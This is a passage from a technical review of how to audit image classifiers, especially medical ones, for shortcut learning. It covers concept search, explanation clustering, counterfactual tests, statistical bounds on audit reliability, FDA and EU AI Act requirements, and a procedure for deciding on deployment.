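*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) showed that networks can learn traces of how an image was taken and processed as shortcuts. Such traces can predict the label because people photograph different things in different ways. In LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Compression settings in ImageNet also differ slightly between classes. The association between settings and class is weak, at 0.047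 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) for the standard version and 0.067 for a larger version with more classes. Networks trained on the larger version encoded more about how an image had been processed, and this interfered more with their recognition of objects.

Those networks could differ in other ways, so the team varied the association directly. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then compressed a chosen share of the training images with their class's setting and the rest with a random one. As this share rose, a linear classifier predicted the compression setting from the trained network's output more accurately. The network's accuracy on ordinary test images eventually fell, while its accuracy on test images with the same planted association rose.

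To measure the interference, the researchers classified each test image by the labelled images most similar to it in the network's output. In one version of the test, images of the correct class had the same compression setting as the test image and all others had a different one. In the other version, they reversed this. If A₁ and A₂ are the two accuracies, the interference is

Δ = |A₁ − A₂|.

A network that ignored compression would have Δ = 0. For a network trained on computer-generated pictures of the ImageNet classes, Δ was 2.0 percentage points for compression and 6.1 for resizing, which the researchers describe as comparable to ordinary ImageNet training. This is a modest effect for a test designed to produce it. A medical collection in which each hospital processes its images differently could have a much stronger association.

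A typed search is unlikely to find a compression shortcut, since captions seldom mention compression. CLIP-type models were among the most sensitive to these traces in the study, but this shows only that they encode the traces, not that they connect them with words. An auditor who pastes rulers into half the images and re-saves only those may accidentally get a concept vector for compression. Saving both halves in the same way avoids this.

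The result of a search also depends on the layer. A ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet encoded the compression setting most clearly in the third of its five blocks and less clearly after that. In a network trained with a strong planted association, the compression traces became clearer all the way to the output. Traces in early layers are therefore normal, but traces that stay strong in the last layers are worth testing.

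That test is simple for compression. The auditor saves copies of the audit images at several quality settings and counts the predictions that change. This requires no image labels, but the auditor must already suspect that compression might matter. Edits of this kind cannot fully imitate a different camera.

Stojnić and colleagues also tried two remedies. Randomly changing colours, blurring and converting images to greyscale during training greatly reduced the sensitivity. For models that were already trained, they added one linear layer to the output and trained it so that a second classifier could no longer predict the compression setting, while keeping the output close to the original. They used only compression settings to train the layer, but it also reduced sensitivity to other kinds of processing and to cameras, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. So an auditor may be able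 to recommend a repair without knowing exactly which trace the model uses.

The planted blur in the 2022 study is a different kind of problem, because it has an obvious name, "blurred background". The researchers had that name and examples of the blur, but the concept test still missed it, and they do not establish why.

### Missing and misleading names

The image-text model also has to connect the artifact with the right words. In the audits of skin models, "tattoo" stood for surgical ink, and searches for left and right found nothing reliable. These cases do not show how often words and artifacts are mismatched.

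Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of vision models for artificial faces, tissue slides and satellite images. They gave a multimodal language model images that activated a feature and images that did not, and it wrote a short description of the difference. They then tested whether a language model could use the description to predict which new images would activate the feature.

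The best F1 scores, averaged over features, were about 70% for tissue slides and 71% for satellite images, compared with 50% for guessing. These descriptions are informative, but an auditor who relies on them will often be wrong about what activates a feature. Bad names explain only part of the error. In a separate test with facial attributes, where the researchers knew the correct names, even those names scored only 88% because the directions themselves were imperfect.

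Describing a feature only by the images that activate it most can lead to misnaming, which matters for typed search. When the language model saw only the images with the highest activations, the scores fell to 64% for tissue and 65% for satellite images. Meissen and colleagues give the example of a feature for hypochromasia (pale staining) that may respond most strongly to empty slides, which are pale but do not show what the feature usually responds to. SemanticLens also describes a component by its most activating images, so it may have the same weakness, though Meissen and colleagues tested language models, not CLIP.

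For tissue and satellite images, the best descriptions came from images drawn at random from roughly the upper half of the activations. Showing more images also helped. With little extra work, an auditor can look at moderately activating images before accepting or dismissing a match. On the artificial faces, however, the most strongly activating images worked best, perhaps because that collection has few odd images.

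Generated pairs of images that differed only in the feature improved the descriptions of faces, where it is clear what removing a pair of glasses means. They worsened the descriptions of tissue and satellite images. It is hard to say what a picture of open water should look like without the water.

### Components that respond to several things

A polysemantic component can hide an artifact behind something else. Suppose that a share f of a component's top images shows a ruler and the rest show hair. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all ruler images have one vector and all hair images another, at right angles to it and of the same length. The cosine similarity between the average vector and the ruler vector is then

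f / √(f² + (1 − f)²).

When all of a component's top images show rulers, f is 1 and the similarity is 1. The similarity falls to 0.71 when half the images show rulers, 0.24 when a fifth do, and 0.11 when a tenth do. Real image vectors overlap more than this calculation assumes, but the ranking is distorted in the same way. A component that reacts to rulers in a fifth of its top images can rank far below one whose top images all slightly resemble a ruler.

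Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, a method from 2024, separate such mixtures by looking at what drives the component. For each of its 100 most activating images, they estimate how much each neuron i in the layer below contributes to component k:

R_i = a_i · ∂a_k/∂a_i,

where a_i is the neuron's activation and the second factor is how steeply the component's activation rises with it. If the component responds to two unrelated things, it probably does so through different neurons below, and the lists of contributions fall into two clusters. Each cluster then serves as a separate "virtual" component with its own set of images.

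In ResNets trained on ImageNet, the researchers found a component that responded to both lipstick and wild boar, and the method separated the two. As measured with CLIP, the method produced more uniform groups of images than clustering by the layer's activations did, probably because activations also reflect everything else in a picture. Two coastal scenes may produce different activations because one has a boat, even if the component responds only to the plants on the horizon.

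The user chooses the number of clusters, and the clustering method always returns that many. It therefore splits even components that respond to only one thing, and a person has to decide whether the parts really differ. The method also depends on the top 100 images. If only three of them show a ruler, two clusters are unlikely to isolate it. Dreyer and colleagues did not test PURE on shortcuts, so it is unclear how many hidden artifacts it would reveal.

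### Shortcuts spread over components and layers

Even a clearly visible and correctly named artifact may have no component of its own. Imagine that a ruler raises the activation of 100 components by 0.3 standard deviations each. If activations vary independently and follow a bell curve, the AUC of a single component for rulers is

Φ(0.3 / √2) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is barely better than guessing, and no component's top images would show mostly rulers. The sum of all 100 components, however, shifts by 0.3 × √100 = 3 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98. The layer as a whole encodes rulers almost perfectly, while a component-by-component search finds nothing.

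Real activations are correlated, so the difference is usually smaller. *Ensuring medical AI safety* measured it for artifacts including plasters, rulers, pacemakers and planted timestamps in VGG16 and ResNet50 networks. Concept activation vectors were generally better than the best single neuron at ranking images with the artifact above clean ones, even though the comparison favoured the single neurons, because the researchers used labelled images to pick the best one. The choice of layer also mattered, since the vectors detected pacemakers near the output but not in earlier layers.

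A shortcut may also depend on many layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov studied this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), using four architectures, each divided into six blocks. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of small photographs so that the digit predicted the class. This raised a ResNet-18's error on clean test images from 4.3% to 25.3%.

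They then let one block learn from clean images while the other five learned from marked ones. If the shortcut depended on a single block, keeping that block clean would remove all the harm. Keeping the most effective block clean removed 49% to 76% of it, depending on the architecture. In the reverse experiment, only one block came from a network trained on marked images and the others learned from clean ones. No single block caused more than 10% of the harm.

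No single block accounts for the whole shortcut, but some blocks contributed far more than others, and which ones did depended on the cue. For a planted link between hair colour and gender in portraits, the fifth block contributed 59% to 65% of the encoding in all four architectures, but for the digit it contributed at most 16%. An auditor who searches only the last layers could therefore miss a watermark more easily than a cue such as gender. The study measured whole blocks, so a single component within a block could still respond clearly to the digit.

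Retraining only the final layer on clean images removed 67% to 88% of the harm in the main experiments. The earlier layers must still have encoded much of what was needed to recognise the objects, but the final layer had learned to make little use of it. Finding components for horns and fur therefore does not show that a model uses them to recognise oxen.

When an artifact is spread across components, the best way to find it is to search for a direction instead of a single component. That search again requires the auditor to suspect the artifact.

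### Looking for shortcuts without a list

Several methods start from the model's behaviour and name the features afterwards. The oldest group clusters explanations. If the model diagnoses most melanoma images from the lesion and a few from a ruler, the explanations for those few should form a separate cluster. *Ensuring medical AI safety* compares several versions of this idea.

In the melanoma model, heatmap clustering found the microscope's black circle because the circle always lies in the same place. It missed rulers because their position varies. Rulers did form a cluster when the researchers grouped the images by how relevant each component was to the diagnosis, a measure that does not depend on position. The researchers also clustered the components by the images for which they were relevant, and found groups that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint.

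No version of the search worked for everything. The team had brightened some chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. This shortcut was not clearly visible in the map of components, but clustering the explanations of individual images revealed it easily. A very common shortcut can also escape notice because it is no longer an outlier. A timestamp planted in gut images did not clearly stand out, and the researchers suggest also examining the model's typical strategies in such cases.

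Each artifact in the study was revealed by at least one method, but the researchers had planted some of the artifacts and knew the others from earlier work. An auditor would face the same clusters without knowing which mattered. An unusual cluster can also represent a rare but valid sign of disease, so a medical expert must make the final judgement.

Another approach cuts the images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their planted artifacts, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

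OSCAR, which compares the heatmaps of three models, can locate shortcuts that people cannot see. It does not need a description of the cue, but it does need an attribute that the cue goes with, such as sex. From the region rankings of the audited model and of a model that predicts sex, it removes whatever the ranking of a model trained on balanced data can explain. It then correlates the remainders e:

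ρ = corr(e_audited, e_sex).

For a ResNet50 trained on chest X-rays in which sex almost perfectly predicted fluid around the lungs, ρ was about 0.9. It fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues made the training data more balanced. A linear probe would have missed the change, because it could predict sex from the network's activations with an AUC of 0.92 after skewed training and 0.91 after balanced training.

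Knowing the suspicious regions did not always help repair the model. When the researchers weakened these regions in a ResNet50 that recognises hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. For the chest X-rays it rose only from 26% to 30%, and in a second network it fell slightly. The researchers suggest that fluid appears in different places in different patients, so no fixed map of regions works for all of them.

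OSCAR also combines all images into one map, which can hide a cue that matters only for some patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) computed the maps image by image and sorted them into eight recurring patterns. It applied this method to five collections, including chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin photographs. In the X-rays, some patterns centred on the shadow of the breast or on areas below the lungs, although the evidence for fluid lay in the lungs.

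An auditor can also use the patterns to decide where to look first. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors. In a vision transformer for chest X-rays, weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the disease regions reduced the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy from 37 to 24 percentage points.

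Weakening the shortcut regions alone was unreliable for tissue slides from different hospitals and skin photographs from different collections. The cues in these images probably include staining, colour and resolution, which affect the whole image, so there is no specific region to weaken.

Both methods require someone to name the attribute, label the images by it, and collect enough balanced data to train two further models. The images should be roughly aligned, so that the same region shows the same part of the body. Someone also has to interpret the highlighted regions, because a breast shadow, for example, is only a candidate for the cue. To choose the attribute, Achara and colleagues suggest starting with slice discovery, which looks for groups of images on which the model makes unusually many errors. A person would then have to work out what the images in such a group share, and test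 the candidate attributes one at a time.

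## How to decide whether a model has passed

A search that finds no shortcuts is reassuring only if it usually finds them when they exist. An auditor can measure how often it does by planting shortcuts, as Adebayo and colleagues did for TCAV, but using the same images, network design and search procedure as the real audit.

### Measuring the audit

Suppose the auditor's colleague trains 40 copies of the model. In 20 of them, the colleague plants a shortcut by adding an artifact to most training images of one class. For the other 20, the colleague spreads the same artifacts evenly over all classes, so the artifacts don't help predict the class. The colleague uses insertion tests to check that only the first 20 copies rely on their artifacts, and gives all 40 to the auditor in random order. The auditor audits each copy in the same way as the real model, with the same list of suspected shortcuts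 and the same thresholds, and records a verdict before learning which copies have planted shortcuts. The hit rate is the share of planted shortcuts that the auditor identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean copies in which the auditor reports a shortcut.

Even a perfect score leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the search misses a share m of such shortcuts, it finds all 20 with probability (1 − m)^20. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

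m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

| Shortcuts planted | Found | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 14% |
| 20 | 19 | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 16 | 20% | 40% |
| 59 | 59 | 0% | 5% |

These bounds hold only for shortcuts like the planted ones. Finding 20 black rulers in the corner is weak evidence that the search would find transparent rulers, and no evidence that it would find compression artifacts. The colleague should therefore vary the artifact's size, position and frequency, and include weak shortcuts that change perhaps a fifth of the predictions. Training 40 copies of a large model may take too much compute. Retraining only the last layers takes less, but the shortcut then cannot spread through the earlier layers as a natural one might, so the measured hit rate may be too high.

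A copy without a planted shortcut may still have a natural one. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained networks on small image collections in which they controlled one misleading cue. In a collection of tissue images, this cue was a colour difference between two hospitals. They clustered the heatmaps to find it, but instead found a black bar that happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue. An auditor who reported the bar might be right, so the colleague should run an insertion test before counting an unexpected answer as a false alarm.

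The same study gives a rough success rate for clustering heatmaps, the method that revealed the blue padding in the aeroplane photographs. Delzer and Bender tried to sort images by the misleading cue this way, and got usable results for five of nine versions of their collections. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%. The test was stricter than an audit, because sorting every image is harder than noticing that a shortcut exists. But the researchers knew what they were looking for and tried many settings, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have matched their results.

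### What an empty result is worth

The hit rate alone does not give the chance that a model with an empty result has a shortcut. That also depends on how common shortcuts are. As an illustration, suppose that 30% of models of this type have one, that the search finds 80% of them, and that it raises a false alarm on 10% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Shortcut | No shortcut |
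|---|---|---|
| Search reports a shortcut | 240 | 70 |
| Search finds nothing | 60 | 630 |

Of the 690 models with an empty result, 60 have a shortcut, so an empty result lowers the probability of a shortcut from 30% to about 9%.

This assumes the 80% detection rate applies to every shortcut, but a trial with planted artifacts from the auditor's list measures only listed ones. Suppose half of all shortcuts are not on the list and the search never finds them. It then finds 120 of the 300 and misses 180. Those 180 are now among 810 empty results, so the remaining risk is about 22%.

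In general, if π is the share of models with a shortcut, c the share of shortcuts on the list, h the hit rate for listed shortcuts and f the false-alarm rate, then

remaining risk = π(1 − ch) / [π(1 − ch) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Half of the shortcuts are unlisted, so even a search that found every listed one would lower the risk only from 22% to 19%. Extending the list to three quarters of all shortcuts, with the hit rate still at 80%, would lower it to 16%. In this example, the auditor gains more from extending the list, by talking to radiographers and looking through training images, than from a better ranking method.

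These figures are invented. An auditor can estimate h and f by planting shortcuts but has to guess π and c, and the remaining risk depends on both guesses. If 60% of models had a shortcut and half of the shortcuts were unlisted, a model with an empty result would be as likely to have a shortcut as not. Reporting the remaining risk for a range of assumptions is therefore better than reporting a single number.

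### Tests that do not look inside the model

A remaining risk of 22% is too high for most medical uses, so the auditor needs evidence from other tests. Ordinary validation accuracy is not enough. In Delzer and Bender's tissue images, one hospital supplied 98% of the healthy tissue and the other 98% of the tissue with breast cancer. The network scored 99.0% on validation images with the same imbalance, but 55.3% on test images divided equally among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Its worst-group accuracy on the test images was 9.2%.

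Worst-group accuracy would have revealed this fault, but only on new images. The network was 100% accurate in every group of its training images because it had memorised the few exceptions. The validation images were new to it, but each rare group had only two, so accuracy in those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. As with planted shortcuts, an auditor needs 59 images from a group, all classified correctly, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate in that group is below 5%. Some groups have no images at all, such as the melanomas with plasters in the skin audit by Dreyer and colleagues.

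Testing a model on images from new sites requires diagnosis labels but no artifact labels. The test can reveal reliance on a hospital's colours, a scanner or the ground under a vehicle, which a typed search is unlikely to find. It will not reveal reliance on a cue that is equally useful at every site, such as a chest drain.

When accuracy does drop, counterfactual images can help to find the cause. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a method that uses them for both detection and repair, called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). One of their tasks was to tell whether a follicle in a rat's ovary was at an early stage or growing. The correct sign is the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The method works as follows:

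1. A generative model changes an image as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer.
2. An expert, called the teacher, compares the two images and decides whether the correct answer has really changed.
3. If it has not, the developers add the new image to the training data with the original label, and retrain the classifier.

Before the repair, the generator could turn an early follicle into a "growing" one by changing its size, so the teacher would reject the change. After the repair, the generator had to change the cells. The share of changes that the teacher accepts,

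feedback accuracy = accepted changes / all changes,

is a measure of how far the classifier relies on the right features. Nobody has to suspect size beforehand or label images by it. The method can even work when the training data contain no exceptions at all, for example if every growing follicle is large.

The full procedure is laborious because it needs a teacher. In the 2026 study, Delzer and Bender generated four changed versions of each training and validation image, so a collection of 1,000 images requires 4,000 comparisons. In most of the experiments, a second network trained on data without the misleading cue took the expert's place. Bender and colleagues tried human teachers on simple drawings of squares, and the human teachers also improved the classifier. An auditor who only wants to detect a shortcut could have an expert judge a sample of perhaps a hundred pairs.

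The method also depends on the generator. On the tissue images, CFKD raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 55.3% to 78.7% with the generator the team recommends. With three older generators, the average stayed the same or fell. So if the changed images show nothing suspicious, a poor generator may be the reason. In another version of the tissue data, CFKD brought no improvement even with the recommended generator. Delzer and Bender could not work out why, partly because judging such images takes a pathologist's knowledge.

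The table compares these tests with concept search.

| Test | What it needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept search | Access to the model's interior, images with the artifact, a name or examples | Listed artifacts, including ones common to all sites or too rare for a group test | Unlisted cues, position, compression, cues spread over many components |
| New sites | Diagnosed images from elsewhere | Unnamed cues that differ between sites | Cues that work at every site |
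| Worst-group accuracy | Images labelled by diagnosis and artifact, with enough in each group | Harm from a known cue, however the model encodes it | Cues that nobody has labelled, groups with too few images |
| Counterfactual images | A good generator and an expert | Visible cues that nobody suspected | Cues that the generator cannot change or the expert cannot see |

Concept search is most useful when there is too little data for the other tests, as with images of plasters next to melanomas. The other tests help most with shortcuts that are hard to describe in words, such as differences between scanners or in tissue colour.

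Passing a second test lowers the remaining risk only if that test can detect shortcuts that the search missed. In the example with a 22% risk, suppose that testing at new sites exposes half of the 180 missed shortcuts and wrongly fails 10% of the 630 clean models. Then 90 of the 657 models that pass both tests have a shortcut, or about 14%. If the missed shortcuts were all like chest drains, the second test would expose none of them and the risk would not fall.

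### Whether a repair can be trusted

An auditor who finds a shortcut will usually ask the developers to repair the model. Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods, starting each time from the same faulty network. The table shows their results, in per cent, for the tissue images with the 98% imbalance. The four methods that use artifact labels were given correct labels.

| Method | What it changes | Artifact labels | Average over groups | Worst group |
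|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.3 | 9.2 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | For some images | 63.2 | 23.0 |
| Group DRO | Retrains all layers with more weight on groups that do badly | For all training and validation images | 72.6 | 53.9 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the artifact's direction from a layer | For some images | 72.1 | 62.6 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | For some images | 81.3 | 68.7 |
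| CFKD | Adds counterfactual images to the training data | None, but needs a teacher | 78.7 | 45.9 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine versions of the collections, but this is not a clear win for several reasons. Bender is an author of both the method and the comparison. The two papers report identical CFKD results for all five tasks they share, so the later paper does not appear to confirm them independently. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, and a team that already had such a network could deploy it instead. For most tasks, the researchers gave deep feature reweighting only eight images per group, all from the original training data, although its inventors recommend using separate images.

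The more important result for deployment is that no repair worked well enough. On the tissue and follicle images, none of the methods raised worst-group accuracy above 76%. Average accuracy is also a poor basis for approval. CFKD's average in the table is 78.7%, even though the network misclassified most of the images in one group.

Delzer and Bender usually got worse results when they used artifact labels obtained by clustering heatmaps. In portraits where bold watermarks appeared mostly on smiling faces, they assigned 30 images to the rare group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. With such labels, RR-ClArC's average on this task fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On the follicles, it left the network at 68.8%, down from 72.5% before the repair.

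Part of the problem was choosing among repaired versions. The researchers tried many settings and kept the one with the best validation score, but for most tasks that score depended heavily on two images per rare group. For the portraits, another of the 20 highest-scoring versions would have done about as well as the best version with correct labels, but the researchers could not identify it from the validation scores. Developers should therefore focus their labelling on the rare groups in the validation set as well as in the training data. Collecting more images also helps, since even the unrepaired networks in the earlier paper improved with larger collections of drawings and portraits.

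### What US and EU rules require

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some health-care AI as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance with nonbinding recommendations on what developers should submit before marketing such a device. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the guidance was still a draft and that completing it was a top priority for the next 12 months. The FDA had put it on its second-tier list the year before.

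In the draft, the FDA notes that many models rely on correlations in the data that may have no plausible biological explanation, which is a fair description of a shortcut. It recommends that developers:

- report performance with confidence intervals, and state the performance criteria they set in advance;
- break the results down by patient characteristics, geographic site and data collection equipment;
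- describe all known limitations;
- submit a risk management file.

Breaking down results by site and equipment could expose reliance on a hospital or scanner, but would not by itself expose reliance on plasters or chest drains, because these differ between patients at the same site. The auditor should therefore add groups for the artifacts on the list. Any shortcut that remains after repair should be listed among the known limitations.

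Repairing a device already on the market can require a new marketing application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can describe planned changes in a "predetermined change control plan" and then make them without a new application for each one. It would make sense to include retraining against shortcuts, and the audit that follows it, in the plan from the start.

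In the European Union, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU product law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*, a commentary on the deal reached in May, says the later date applies to medical devices and expects them to have to comply with both the AI Act and the existing medical-device regulations. The European Commission may later reduce the overlap, since the amendment allows delegated acts that limit AI Act requirements where other EU law covers the same ground (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU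 approves Digital Omnibus on AI*).

One of the amendment's changes, already in force, widens the legal basis for processing certain data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help with group tests by making it easier to obtain sensitive labels such as ethnicity, which are needed to compute accuracy for each group. Labels for rulers or drains seldom raise this legal difficulty.

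### A decision procedure

The auditor and the developers should agree on the limits before the audit, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. They need at least a highest acceptable insertion rate for each artifact and a lowest acceptable worst-group accuracy. It helps to convert the rates into numbers of patients. If a clinic examines 50,000 skin photographs a year, 0.7% of them show a plaster, and the plaster changes the model's answer in a fifth of those, then about 70 patients a year get a different answer because of a plaster. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the changed answers are missed melanomas.

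| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Editing the images, or comparing matched patients, shows that an artifact changes predictions by more than the limit | Block deployment, retrain and repeat the audit |
| Accuracy is too low in one group or at a new site, and the cause is unknown | Block deployment and look for the cause, starting with counterfactual images and the components that match no description |
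| The search often misses planted shortcuts, or the audit images lack the artifact | Count the artifact as untested, and block deployment if it will occur in use and no other test covers it |
| The artifact changes some predictions, but fewer than the limit | Deploy only with the limitation stated to users, and monitor images that show the artifact |
| The search finds a matching component, but inserting the artifact changes nothing | Do not block deployment, but record the match and repeat the insertion test after every update |
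| The search finds nothing, it performed well on planted shortcuts, and the model passes the other tests | Deploy for the sites and equipment tested, with monitoring |

Concluding that an artifact changes nothing requires enough images. If the artifact changes none of 200 predictions, the 95% upper bound on the insertion rate is about 1.5%. With 20 images, the bound is 14%, which may be above the limit.

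After a network is retrained, the auditor has to repeat the whole audit, because the network may have learned another shortcut. The repeat audit needs new test images, since the developers may have used the old ones to choose the repair. It also needs new examples of the artifact, because a network retrained with ten pasted rulers may have learned to ignore those ten and still respond to others. A pruned network needs the same tests, since pruning barely helped the melanoma classifier.

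The audit report should contain enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work and reach the same decision:

- the exact version of the model, and the intended patients, sites and equipment;
- the list of suspected artifacts, who compiled it, and which artifacts the auditor could not test;
- the source of the audit images, with the number that show each artifact in each class;
- the queries, layers, image-text model and thresholds, including control queries;
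- the hits and false alarms on planted shortcuts, with upper bounds and a description of what the colleague planted;
- every match, including those that further tests did not confirm;
- insertion rates by class, and accuracy by group and site, with the number of images behind each figure;
- the estimated remaining risk, with the assumptions about how common shortcuts are and how many the list covers;
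- the limits agreed in advance, the decision, and the changes that would require a new audit, such as retraining or a new scanner.
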